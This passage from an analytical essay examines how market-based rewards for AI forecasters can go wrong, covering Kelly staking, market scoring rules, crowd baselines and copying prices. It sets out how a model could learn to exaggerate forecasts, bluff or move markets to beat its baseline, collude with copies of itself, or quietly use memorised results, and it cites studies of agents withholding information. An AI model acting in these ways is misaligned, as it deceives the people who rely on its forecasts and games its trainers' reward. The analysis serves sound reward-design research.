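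Take a bankroll of $100, a market at 60% and a forecast of 70%. The stake is $25, and the bankroll becomes $116.67 if the event happens and $75 if it doesn't. In general, it is multiplied by p/b or by (1 − p)/(1 − b). The logarithm of this growth is

ln(p/b) if the event happens, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) if it doesn't,

which is exactly the log score difference. Honesty is therefore the unique best report. By the same token, the price cancels in group-relative training if every answer starts from the same bankroll, and the model learns what it would have learned from the plain log score.

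This works only if the reward is the logarithm of wealth. If the reward is wealth in dollars, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100% and staking everything. Doing so gives an expected bankroll of $116.67, compared with $104.17 for reporting 70%, but carries a 30% chance of losing everything.

### A price that moves with the trade

Forecasters gain by exaggerating under the proportional rule because they can buy any number of shares at the original price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the market scoring rule, under which the price gets worse as a trade gets larger. Anyone may replace the market's current forecast with their own. They receive the new forecast's score and pay the score of the one they replaced, so their profit is the difference between the two.

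In practice, a program called an automated market maker sells shares at a price that rises with each purchase. Under the Brier version, moving the price from 50% to 60% means buying 0.2 shares at an average of 55 cents. A trader who believes the probability is 60% expects to make 5 cents per share, or 1 cent in total. If the same trader instead moved the price from 50% to 100%, they would buy one share at an average of 75 cents and expect to lose 15 cents. The rising price costs the buyer an extra (p − b)², which cancels the bonus.

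Hanson proposed the market scoring rule in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* for markets with too few traders, where ordinary betting fails because nobody takes the other side. A sponsor covers the payments, but each trader pays off the previous one, so the sponsor owes only the difference in score between the last forecast and the first. The rule guarantees an incentive to be honest only for someone who trades once, since a trader who can return may gain by misleading the market first.

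Today's largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of outstanding offers. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated market makers need a subsidy for every market and can't adjust their pricing to news. In a busy order book, a small trade barely moves the price, so it barely reduces the bonus for disagreeing with the market.

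A different staking rule would remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose sellers offer 100 Yes shares at 60 cents, 100 at 65 and 100 at 75, and the rule buys every share priced below the model's forecast. If the model's estimate is 70% and it reports that, the rule buys the first 200 shares, for an expected profit of $15. Reporting 80% would also buy the last 100, at an expected loss of $5 on those shares. Reporting 62% would buy only the first 100, for an expected profit of $10. An honest report maximizes expected profit for any set of offers, though other reports that buy the same shares earn the same reward.

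### How profit and accuracy come apart

Gu and colleagues derive a matching bet for every strictly proper score and show that its expected profit is

score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the expected difference between the forecaster's score and the market's. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the Brier score it is the (p − b)² bonus. The liquidity loss is the extra cost that arises because buying pushes up the price. With an automated market maker, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel.

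If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, a forecaster who beats the market's score is guaranteed a positive expected profit. Gu and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial variations, no other bet offers this guarantee. They call the strategy "proper betting", but its profit isn't necessarily a proper reward. The theorem shows that accuracy leads to profit, but not that profit requires accuracy or that the most accurate report earns the most.

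Their examples show how other bets fail. In one, a market gives three outcomes probabilities of 10%, 89% and 1%, a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster has the better Brier score, mainly because the market is overconfident about the second outcome. But betting only on the largest disagreement means buying the first outcome for 10 cents when it is worth 5 cents.

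In another example, a forecaster has a better Brier score than the market but loses 28% of its bankroll on average with Kelly stakes. The market gives three outcomes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The log score ranks the two the other way. The forecaster's is much worse than the market's, by 0.64 on average, because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. A forecaster with a better expected log score than the market can't expect to lose money with Kelly stakes at fair prices.

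Gu and colleagues also simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using Kalshi's and Polymarket's quoted prices and assuming the bets didn't move those prices. Some results for Brier-based stakes follow, as percentages of the money spent. Letters mark different prompts given to the same model.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
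| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −23.8 | +23.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Ten of the 18 models made money, but only five scored better than the market. Qwen's profit could be luck, but the profit of GPT-5.5 (B) was statistically distinguishable from zero, even though its forecasts were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the market price.

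Forecasters with the same accuracy can also have very different returns. The paper simulates four forecasters who have identical Brier scores but differ in how far they stray from the market price and how often their large disagreements with it prove right. When all four beat the market's score by the same amount, their returns ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four trailed it by the same amount, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

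Full Kelly staking wiped out the bankrolls of 17 of the 18 models, including several that beat the market. Gu and colleagues blame overestimated edges, which Kelly staking compounds. Their formula may be partly responsible. As printed, it stakes |p − b|/(1 − b) of the bankroll whether the bet is Yes or No, where p is the forecast and b is the market price. That is too much for No bets when the price is above 50%. If the forecast is 80% and the price is 90%, the formula stakes the whole bankroll, when the correct Kelly stake is 11%.

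In a live test on Kalshi, an agent using Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, after $26 in fees. Leaving out its three best and three worst trades cuts the return from 80% to 24%, so a few trades made most of the money. The agent kept adjusting its positions as prices changed, and profit from such trading depends partly on predicting the next price. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of an event but predicts that the market will fall from 60% to 55% tomorrow, it would do best to bet against the event today. A reward based on short-term gains could therefore teach it to forecast the market instead of the event.

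### Log wealth over a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses log wealth as a reward for agents that choose their own stakes. An agent starts with a bankroll and historical data, then bets on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. After each day of matches, its reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its new bankroll to its old one. These rewards add up to the log growth of the bankroll over the season, so the agent can't gain by shifting profits from one day to another.

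The agent has to bet at least a small amount on every matchday, at bookmakers' odds that include a margin of about 5.3%. If the bookmaker spreads that margin evenly, a bet with a true 50% chance of paying $1 costs about 53 cents.

All five models lost money on average over five runs each. GPT-5.4 did best with an average return of −7.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at −11.2%, while Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

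Every model had a worse average log score than the market on the bets it placed, by 0.016 for the best two and 0.080 for Kimi. Profit and accuracy therefore agreed here, but poor staking made the losses worse. In nine runs the agent used no principled rule for sizing its bets. In seven runs, which may overlap with those nine, it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. One Kimi agent wrote a correct Kelly function, repeatedly failed to call the betting tool in the right format, and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. One GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets, which is what a log-wealth reward should encourage.

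These results also suggest that the reward would be noisy for training, because GPT-5.4's returns ranged from −33% to +34% across runs on the same matches. Bankruptcy needs special treatment, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A model betting on old seasons may also remember the scores. Grady and colleagues told agents to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to confiscate their bankrolls if they didn't. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew the result of one match, but it followed its statistical model anyway. The researchers saw no sign of cheating, but training on profits from past matches would reward a model for using such memories without revealing it.

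### Fees, thin markets and risk limits

Trading costs create a range of forecasts that earn nothing. If Yes shares cost 62 cents to buy and sell for only 58, a forecaster whose probability is between 58% and 62% should not trade. All reports in that range get a reward of zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Most real edges over a busy market are only a few points, so many of the edges a trainer would like to reward earn nothing. Costs do help in one way, because they make a model with no information lose money on average when it bets.

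In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. Each model lost between 16% and 31%. In the last four weeks the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost 1.1% on average, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi. They could choose their own markets on Polymarket. Some hardly traded there, and the model with the best return, 0%, made no trades.

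Thin markets add a different kind of noise, because the reward depends on how many shares other people are offering. In the live test by Gu and colleagues, only 236 of 396 orders were filled. If orders fill more easily when better-informed traders want the other side, the completed trades are a biased sample of the model's judgments.

Limiting the size of bets can reward a model for misreporting its belief. Traders often stake only a quarter of the Kelly amount because their probabilities may be wrong. If a trainer applies this rule automatically and rewards log wealth, a model can restore the full Kelly stake by exaggerating its disagreement with the market fourfold. For example, if the market is at 60% and the model believes 65%, its best report is 80%, because a quarter of the Kelly stake for 80% equals the full stake for 65%. To avoid this, a trainer can reward the forecast with an ordinary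 score and apply the quarter-Kelly rule only when placing real bets.

A cap on the stake does less harm. Zhang and colleagues limit the stake in any one market to 15% of the account. Honesty remains optimal, but with Kelly stakes and a market at 60%, every forecast above 66% hits the cap, so forecasts of 70% and 95% earn the same reward.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows how much such choices matter by replaying one agent's past forecasts on Polymarket under several trading rules. Staking $10 on each of 58 trades lost 10.7%. Dividing the same total in proportion to how far each forecast was from the market price lost 55.5%, because the forecasts furthest from the price were often wrong. A combination of filters, risk limits and quarter-Kelly stakes made 15.9% on 42 trades. The exact figures mean little with so few trades, but every rule was applied to the same forecasts,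 whose average Brier loss on resolved questions was 0.329, worse than forecasting 50% every time.

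## When the forecast changes the baseline

A trade can move the price it is scored against, and so can a published forecast if other people read it. The proof that score differences reward honesty assumes that neither moves the price.

### What the baseline may depend on

The reward is S(p, y) − B, where S is a strictly proper score for forecast p and outcome y, and B is usually the baseline's score. Only an honest report maximizes the expected reward if, for each outcome, the expected value of B doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. B can still differ between questions, dates and outcomes. It can even come from a later price, as long as the forecast didn't affect that price.

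*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) uses this argument to explain why a market scoring rule gives a trader an incentive to report honestly on a single trade, since the trader cannot control the previous forecast.

The condition is sufficient for honest reporting but not necessary. In the betting schemes of Lambert and colleagues, for example, bettors still have an incentive to report honestly even though the average subtracted from each bettor's score includes that score. The incentive can fail when the baseline's forecast incorporates the report.

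In most training runs, the model's forecast can't affect the baseline, because the runs use resolved questions and prices recorded before the model answered. A forecast can affect the baseline in live forecasting, in simulated markets and in training runs where several models see each other's forecasts.

### A crowd that includes the forecaster

Suppose the baseline is a crowd average in which the forecaster's own report has weight w and the other forecasts, with mean c, have weight 1 − w. The baseline is then b = wp + (1 − w)c. Under the Brier score difference, a forecaster with belief q expects

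(q − b)² − (q − p)².

Moving p towards q makes the report more accurate, but it also drags the baseline towards q and makes it harder to beat. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q − p = w(q − b), and substituting for b gives the best report,

p = (q + wc)/(1 + w).

With q = 0.70, c = 0.50 and w = 0.10, the best report is 68%. The best report goes only 1/(1 + w) of the way from the others' forecast to the forecaster's own belief, which is 91% of the way here and two thirds when w is one half. With the log score, the best report in this example is almost the same, 68.4%.

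The incentive to shade the report is weak in a large crowd. At w = 0.10, shading raises the expected edge from 0.0324 to 0.0327, a gain of 1%. At w = 0.50, the gain is 33%.

Group-relative training doesn't remove this distortion, because each answer is scored against a slightly different baseline. With the same numbers, a model's answers of 60%, 70% and 80% have expected edges of 0.026, 0.032 and 0.019. Under a plain Brier reward, the 60% and 80% answers would do equally well, since both are ten points from the model's belief of 70%. Here the 60% answer, which is nearer the crowd, does better, so training pulls forecasts towards the crowd.

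If the baseline is a median instead, the effect depends on whether the number of other forecasters is even or odd. If it is even, the median is a single forecast, and honesty remains optimal, but other reports can earn the same reward. For example, if the two middle forecasts are 50% and 80% and the forecaster believes 70%, any report between 50% and 80% becomes the median and earns exactly zero, so the reward doesn't favour 70% over 55%. If the number of others is odd, the median is the midpoint of two forecasts, one of which may be the forecaster's own. When it is, w = 0.50, and the pull towards the crowd is much stronger.

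### Misleading the crowd first

Leaving the forecaster out of the average doesn't help if the other forecasters read its report and respond. Suppose a market starts at 50%, the forecaster believes 80%, and everyone else copies its first report. The forecaster then reports again, and only this second report is scored, with the new market price as the baseline. If its first report is honest, the market moves to 80% and it can expect no gain over the baseline. If it reports 20% first and 80% second, its expected reward is 0.6² = 0.36.

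Counting both reports equally removes the gain in this example. The false report of 20% costs an expected 0.27 against the opening price, which reduces the total to 0.09. The table gives the expected rewards for several first reports, each followed by an honest 80%:

| First report | Only the later report counts | Both reports count |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
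| 0% | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column is constant because the first report's score is added in the first round and subtracted in the second, when the market has copied the report and become the baseline. The total is the final report's score minus the opening price's score, so lying in the first report neither raises nor lowers it.

This cancellation is exact only if the others copy the report in full. If they move only a fraction w of the way towards it, the expected total is the expression from the previous section plus a constant, and the best first report is again (q + wc)/(1 + w), where c is now the opening price. If they move halfway, the best first report is 70%, which earns 0.120 in total, compared with 0.1125 for 80%. If they overreact and move one and a half times the distance to the report, a first report of 20% earns 0.29, while an honest one earns only 0.11.

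### When bluffing still pays

Other traders can have good reason to overreact to a false report, because they combine it with their own evidence. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies this in markets that use a logarithmic market scoring rule and pay for every trade. It defines bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and profit from their mistakes.

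In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and the market is about whether both coins landed heads. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. With fair coins, the price starts at 25%. Suppose Alice's coin landed tails, so she knows the event is impossible. Under the Brier version of the market, she earns 0.06 by moving the price straight to zero. If she moves it to 50% instead, as she would with heads, she loses 0.19 on that trade. But half the time Bob has heads, believes her and moves the price to 100%, and she then earns 1 by moving it to zero. Her expected total is 0.31, five times what she would earn by trading honestly.

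A wary Bob would not trust her completely. Chen and colleagues derive an equilibrium for the log score, assuming Alice can only tell the truth or pretend to have heads. By their formula, with fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads, he raises the price only to 75%, and Alice then expects the same profit, 0.29, from bluffing as from honesty. The possibility of bluffing makes the market less accurate even when Alice is telling the truth, because Bob can't be sure her trade is honest.

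Whether a trader gains by bluffing depends on how the traders' signals are related. In the coin game, neither coin gives any clue about the other, and each is worth more in combination. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are independent in this way and each always adds something, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. When signals are instead independent given the outcome, the only equilibrium is for traders to reveal everything at the first opportunity. Their example is a market on whether a factory used good materials, in which each customer knows only whether their own product broke. The customers' evidence overlaps, so a trader who waits loses part of their evidence's value to whoever trades first.

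The evidence on a forecasting question can be overlapping or complementary. Two models that have each found a different poll hold overlapping evidence about an election. If one model has found that a bill will come to a vote this week and another has found that the last undecided senator supports it, their evidence is complementary, and each has an incentive to mislead the other or keep quiet.

*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, by Gao, Zhang and Chen, shows that when traders' signals are independent of each other, a trader who will trade last reveals nothing until the other has finished trading, so traders compete to delay. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, in which people behaved much as Chen and colleagues had predicted when everyone knew the order of trading in advance.

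### Peers that are copies of the model

A trainer might use other copies of the model as the crowd. These copies are a legitimate baseline if they forecast separately. But if they can read one another's messages and each is rewarded with its own score minus its partner's, a copy gains as much reward from a message that raises its partner's loss by 0.05 as from reducing its own loss by 0.05.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gives some evidence on whether language models exploit such openings. Galanis put three agents in each simulated market and gave them private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. In some markets, the agents could also post public messages. Eight of the twelve teams were three copies of one model, such as GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

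The agents withheld information. In 99% of markets their public messages were, on average, shorter than the private notes they wrote for themselves. But they showed little sign of planning. They became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when they knew it would run for nine rounds. Instructing them to maximise profit over all future rounds had no effect. Telling them what had happened in earlier markets made them more deceptive but didn't make prices more accurate.

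This is only mildly reassuring for training, because Galanis prompted existing models and didn't reward them for profit. A model can learn to bluff through reinforcement learning without planning to, since the training reinforces early trades that tend to precede large later gains. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading algorithms that used reinforcement learning colluded.

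Copies could also collude against a mixed crowd. Suppose ten copies each have a 5% weight in a crowd average, all believe 70%, and the other forecasters say 50%. If each copy is rewarded for its own edge, its best report is about 69.5%, according to the formula for self-inclusion. If every copy is rewarded for the team's total, the best report for each is 63%, because their combined weight is 50%. This raises their average edge from 0.010 to 0.013 but makes each copy's forecast worse. With the Peer score and no outside forecasters, the team's total is always zero, so a team reward would provide no training signal.

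Collusion can be worse when traders also influence the event. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market in which two people bet on a result that depends on their votes. If the first trader thinks the second is likely enough to trade too, she sets a price that lets them split the profit. That price no longer reflects how either of them would otherwise have voted.

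Even without collusion, a market of AI agents can be a poor baseline. In the two easier versions of Galanis's experiment, the median market's probability for the correct answer was almost 100%. In the hardest version it was 50%, although the agents' clues together determined the answer. A later run with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest. A forecaster may be able to beat such a price without outside information by reasoning better about what the other agents know.

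Nearly identical bots already compete in public tournaments. Metaculus itself ran more than a third of the 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament, using the same prompt for different models. Eleven of its bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, and had similar scores. Each counts as a separate peer, so a mistake that all eleven make lowers the baseline eleven times as much as the same mistake by one bot.

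### How much AI moves the crowd

How much a model influences its own baseline depends on how much of the crowd is AI. Metaculus leaves bots out of its published median by default, but it can't leave out people who ask a chatbot before forecasting. Prediction markets don't filter out bots. Galanis notes that the brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts and have them trade.

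The most detailed count of automated trading is Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), which covers 1.65 billion trades between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, classed an account as automated if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of accounts met this test, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money. By August 2026, trades with an automated account on at least one side made up 49% of the money traded, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

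These figures measure automation rather than AI. Many of the accounts may run simple programs that react to other prices. The test would also miss a language model that researches a question for ten minutes and trades twice a day, as an AI forecaster probably would. Automated accounts handled 55% of the money in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but 16% when settlement was more than a week away. Forecasting benchmarks often use questions with these longer horizons.

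Trading volume also overstates influence on prices. Columbia researchers estimated that wash trading, in which linked accounts trade with each other to make a market look active, made up about 20% of Polymarket's volume in early October 2025 (reported in Fortune, 2025). The share had been around 60% the previous December and 5% in May.

A single trader can have a lasting effect in a small market. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to a bet that raised the price by five points, a bet that lowered it by five points, or no bet. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly within the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and in those where another platform had a market on the same question. Manifold had only about 10,000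 active users and ran mainly on play money, though a follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

A forecaster rewarded for its edge over a market can gain by pushing the market away from its own belief. If it believes 70%, pushing the market from 60% down to 55% more than doubles its expected edge, from 0.01 to 0.0225, provided the reward ignores the cost of moving the market.

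### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to exclude the forecaster from the crowd, as Metaculus does in its Peer score and did in its older Relative score. Losing one forecast makes the baseline slightly noisier. Excluding copies of the forecaster as well adds more noise and requires knowing which bots share a model or a developer. Exclusion also doesn't correct for other forecasters who have already reacted to the reported forecast, and no one can subtract a trader's influence from a market price afterwards.

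A trainer can instead freeze the baseline before the forecaster's first public report. If the trainer scores all the forecaster's later reports against this baseline, the forecaster can no longer make it easier to beat by moving the market. However, the frozen baseline becomes stale. If a trainer freezes a price of 60% on Monday and news on Friday makes the event 95% likely, anyone who reads the news and reports 95% has an expected edge of 0.12.

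Freezing the baseline when a market opens would also make it much easier to beat. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts, made without seeing market prices, with those prices at five points in the life of 150 Kalshi markets. Just after opening, four models beat the market, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average loss 17% lower than the market's. Just before closing, none did, and Claude Opus 4.5's average loss was 83% higher than the market's.

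If reports stay private until scoring, no one can react to them, so the baseline doesn't have to be stale. It can be the price at the moment of the forecast or even a later one. This has almost no drawback in training, since a model in training doesn't need to publish its forecasts. On a public platform, it deprives readers of current forecasts and stops forecasters from correcting one another. A model that trades can't keep its forecasts private, because other traders can see its order as soon as it moves the price.

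When reports have to be public and repeated, Chen and colleagues propose multiplying traders' profits by a factor that shrinks each round, which reduces what a trader can gain by bluffing early and profiting later. They prove that in a market with two traders whose signals are independent, the price then approaches the best forecast from all the evidence, and the error shrinks exponentially as trading continues. But their traders receive all their information at the start. When news keeps arriving, the same discount would also reduce the reward for updating on it.

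## Copying the crowd and deferring to it

In most training runs, a model can't move the market price, but it can often see it. Suppose the price is 60% and the model has found evidence that doubles the odds of the event. If traders don't know about that evidence, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 3:1, and the right report is 75%. If traders have already acted on it, the price already reflects it, and the right report is 60%.

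A model that copies the crowd reports 60% whether or not traders already know the evidence. Informed deference means reporting 60% when they know it and 75% when they don't. The opposite mistake to copying is to treat all evidence as new and always report 75%. In this example, copying adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier loss when the evidence is new to traders, and the opposite mistake adds the same amount when they already know it.

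The model often can't determine which case applies. If both seem equally likely, its best report is the midpoint, 67.5%. In *TimeSeek*, Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a choice between forecasting directly, searching first and deferring to the price. That is a useful way to decide when to search, but choosing only between the model's probability and the market's is too crude. In this example, reporting either 60% or 75% instead of 67.5% would add 0.0056 to the expected loss.

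### Why a proper reward favours informed deference

The model's context, including the question, the evidence and the price, supports some probability q. Under a strictly proper score, q is the best report in each context, so no policy has a better average score over many questions than reporting q every time.

The price is part of the evidence and usually deserves a lot of weight, but copying it is the best policy only if nothing else in the context ever adds useful information. Otherwise, copying worsens the Brier score by an average of (q − b)², where b is the price and q is the probability given all the evidence. The best forecast can differ from the price even without other evidence. If events priced at 90% happen 93% of the time, the best forecast for an event priced at 90% is 93%.

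Subtracting the market's score doesn't change how much score a forecaster loses by copying the price, so a reward for beating the price discourages copying exactly as much as a reward for accuracy does.

This argument applies only to contexts that occur in training. If every training question comes from a busy market about to close, other evidence rarely adds anything to the market price, and copying the price is nearly optimal. Such training does little to teach the model how to use the price from a thinly traded market.

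The argument also doesn't guarantee that the model can work out q. If the evidence is new to traders in only 10% of cases, and the model can't recognise those cases, its best report is 61.5%, which looks almost the same as copying.

### Hidden, displayed and leaked prices

The information available to a model affects what it learns far more than subtracting the baseline's score does. Suppose a model starts with a forecast of 50% and can run only one search. It could look up a widely reported poll that traders already know about, which would move its forecast to 80% or 20%, or a court filing they have overlooked, which would move it to 60% or 40%.

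If the trainer hides the market price, the poll lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the filing. Subtracting the hidden price's score from the model's doesn't change either reduction, so even a reward for beating the market would teach the model to look up what traders already know.

If the trainer shows the model the price, and the poll has already moved it to 80%, the model gains nothing by looking up the poll. If the poll and the filing are independent given the outcome, reading the filing would move the forecast to about 86% or 73% and improve the expected score by 0.004. Rewarding accuracy alone then teaches the model to look for information that traders have missed.

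The advantage of hiding the price is that the model has to learn to forecast without it. Lee and colleagues withheld prices in *TimeSeek* to prevent anchoring, and Afifi and colleagues hid them in training for a similar reason.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) compared the forecasts that language models made on 4,974 questions when they could and couldn't see an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Seeing the outside forecast made the models slightly more accurate, and their average Brier loss fell from 0.102 to 0.098. The average gap between the models' forecasts and the outside ones shrank from 12.6 points to 7.2. But the largest improvement that a weighted combination of the two could make on the outside forecast alone fell by half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007.

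An ideal forecaster would lose nothing by seeing the outside forecast, since it could work out the best combination itself. The fall suggests that the models discarded some of what they knew, as they would if they were copying. Tiwari and colleagues caution that imitation may not be the only cause. The models also had no search tools and no training on this task, so the result is only a starting point and doesn't show what they would learn from a reward.

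The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 whether companies would say certain words on their earnings calls. Telling the model to start from the market price and update it, instead of just listing the price with the other information, cut the Brier loss from 0.167 to 0.147. The price alone still did better, at 0.140.

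Paleka and colleagues point out that human forecasts may also leak to a model through its training data or through search, because many test questions come from forecasting platforms. One example is a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

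A good score is hard to interpret when a model can look up the crowd's forecast. *ForecastBench* scores unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, so a model that finds the current one gets a near-perfect score on them. Repeating the crowd is a strong strategy even on resolved questions. It scores about 81.5 on the benchmark's 100-point index, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

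In training, letting the model find the market price through search is worse than showing it openly. If the price is hard to find but raises the reward a lot, the model learns to search for it instead of for other evidence. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) guards against this in its benchmark by saving search results while the questions are open and removing any that show the question's own price. A price remembered from pretraining is harder to remove and may be months old. If a model recalls 50% when the current price is a well-founded 60%, copying from memory has an expected edge of −0.01.

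### Why learning can stall at copying

A reward may not teach a model informed deference, even when that is the optimal policy, because simply copying the price can do almost as well. Suppose a model would forecast 45% without seeing the market price, the price is 60%, and the best forecast given everything in the context is 65%. Moving from 45% to 60% lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.0375, and moving on to 65% lowers it by only another 0.0025. Copying the price therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement.

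The remaining gain is small compared with the noise in outcomes. The improvement from 45% to 60% reaches two standard errors after about 58 independent questions, while the improvement from 60% to 65% takes about 1,460.

That comparison also assumes the model adjusts the price in the right direction. Suppose the best report is equally likely to be 55% or 65%. A model that adjusts the price by five points beats copying only if it chooses the right direction more than three quarters of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, its best adjustment is one point, which gains an average of 0.0001 per question. A model learning to improve on the price will therefore usually do worse than copying at first, unless its early adjustments are tiny.

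Group-relative training can weaken the signal further. If all eight answers to a question repeat the price, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. If only 1% of the model's answers differ from the price, about 92% of groups of eight will contain only answers that repeat it.

A penalty for each search can make copying the best policy. If a search would move the forecast from 60% to either 65% or 55%, it raises the expected reward by 0.0025 before the penalty. With a penalty of 0.003 per search, the model scores higher on average by skipping the search and repeating the market price.

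One response is to train on a less noisy target than the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) attributes earlier weak training results to noisy outcomes and uses prices from heavily traded markets instead. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes choosing prices over outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. If the model can see the target price, the bias is extreme, because the model can get a perfect score by copying it.

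Scoring against a later price avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues' proposal for large-scale training of forecasters suggests that a price recorded after the forecast but before the outcome can sometimes be a better target than the current price or the outcome. Suppose the price is 60% now and will be either 75% or 55% next week, with equal probability. The best prediction of next week's price is 65%, and its advantage over 60% reaches two standard errors after 64 questions, compared with 1,460 when forecasts are scored against outcomes.

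However, this method rewards the model for forecasting the later market price. If traders never discover the court filing, that price won't reflect it, and the model will learn that the filing doesn't matter.

Trainers can also choose questions where the price leaves more room for improvement. Detecting a ten-point gap between the price and the best report takes about a quarter as many questions as detecting a five-point gap. Newly opened markets are natural candidates, because some of the models in *TimeSeek* beat the price there.

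### Showing the price and measuring the edge

Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks measure how much better a model forecasts than the human crowd. Such benchmarks can openly provide the model with past market data. They point out that human forecasters can also see the crowd's forecast, but have an incentive to beat it.

Showing every model the market price is a good solution to leaks in a benchmark. No model gains an advantage by finding the price, and copying it scores exactly zero, as long as the displayed price and the baseline come from the same moment. If a model is shown Tuesday's price of 70% but the benchmark compares its forecast with Monday's 60%, copying has an expected edge of 0.01 when Tuesday's price is right.

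A program that copies the market price scores zero against the market, but it can still rank highly. Every model that Tao and colleagues tested trailed the market, so such a program would have topped their ranking. A benchmark therefore needs to include this program in its ranking, so that readers can see which models beat it.

The proposal does less for training. People who only repeat the crowd win little money or reputation, so they have a reason to spend their effort elsewhere. Subtracting the market price's score from a model's score doesn't create that incentive in training. A plain accuracy reward would have the same effect if the model were shown the price.

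A more serious objection is that a model trained with prices may depend on them. Lee and colleagues, in the proposal for large-scale training, say that one of the main reasons to build AI forecasters is to match the accuracy of markets on a wider range of problems. For example, a company that wants to know whether a supplier will miss a deadline has no market to consult. In the earlier example, the copier is only 0.0025 worse than the best forecast when it can see the price. If it forecasts 45% without the price when the right answer is still 65%, it is 0.04 worse. Training that always shows the price can't reveal this weakness, because the model never has to forecast without it.

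A trainer can remove the price from a random share of questions. A proper reward then favours the best forecast from the evidence alone when there is no price, and from the evidence and the price together when there is one. These goals don't conflict, although they compete for training time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* treats the crowd forecast as an optional input in this way, partly because one of its question sets has no market prices.

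Which result matters more depends on the user. A trader already has the price and needs a model that improves on it. The company with the unreliable supplier needs a model that is accurate without a price.

### Rewarding a better combined forecast

If users will combine the model's forecast with the market price, a trainer could reward the accuracy of the combination. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish *replacement advantage*, which is how much better the model's forecast is than the outside forecast, from *combination value*, which is how much the best weighted combination of the two improves on the outside forecast. A model with a negative replacement advantage can still have positive combination value. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, a system that was less accurate than the market received about a third of the weight in a combination that beat both.

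Rewarding the combination changes the best report. If the final forecast is the average of the report and the price, it equals q when

p = 2q − b.

With b = 0.60 and q = 0.65, the best report is 70%, because averaging it with the price gives 65%. If the report has weight w in the combination, the best report is b + (q − b)/w, which is about 77% at w = 0.30.

When a model disagrees strongly with the market price, even a forecast of 0% or 100% may not move the combination of the two far enough. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the price is 45%, the model's forecast is 80%, and a combination with 70% of the weight on the price is 55.5%. If the evidence supports 80%, a model rewarded for the accuracy of the combination would report 100%, but that would raise the combination only to 61.5%. Kim and colleagues didn't train on this reward. They gave the price most of the weight because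 language models can overreact to weak evidence.

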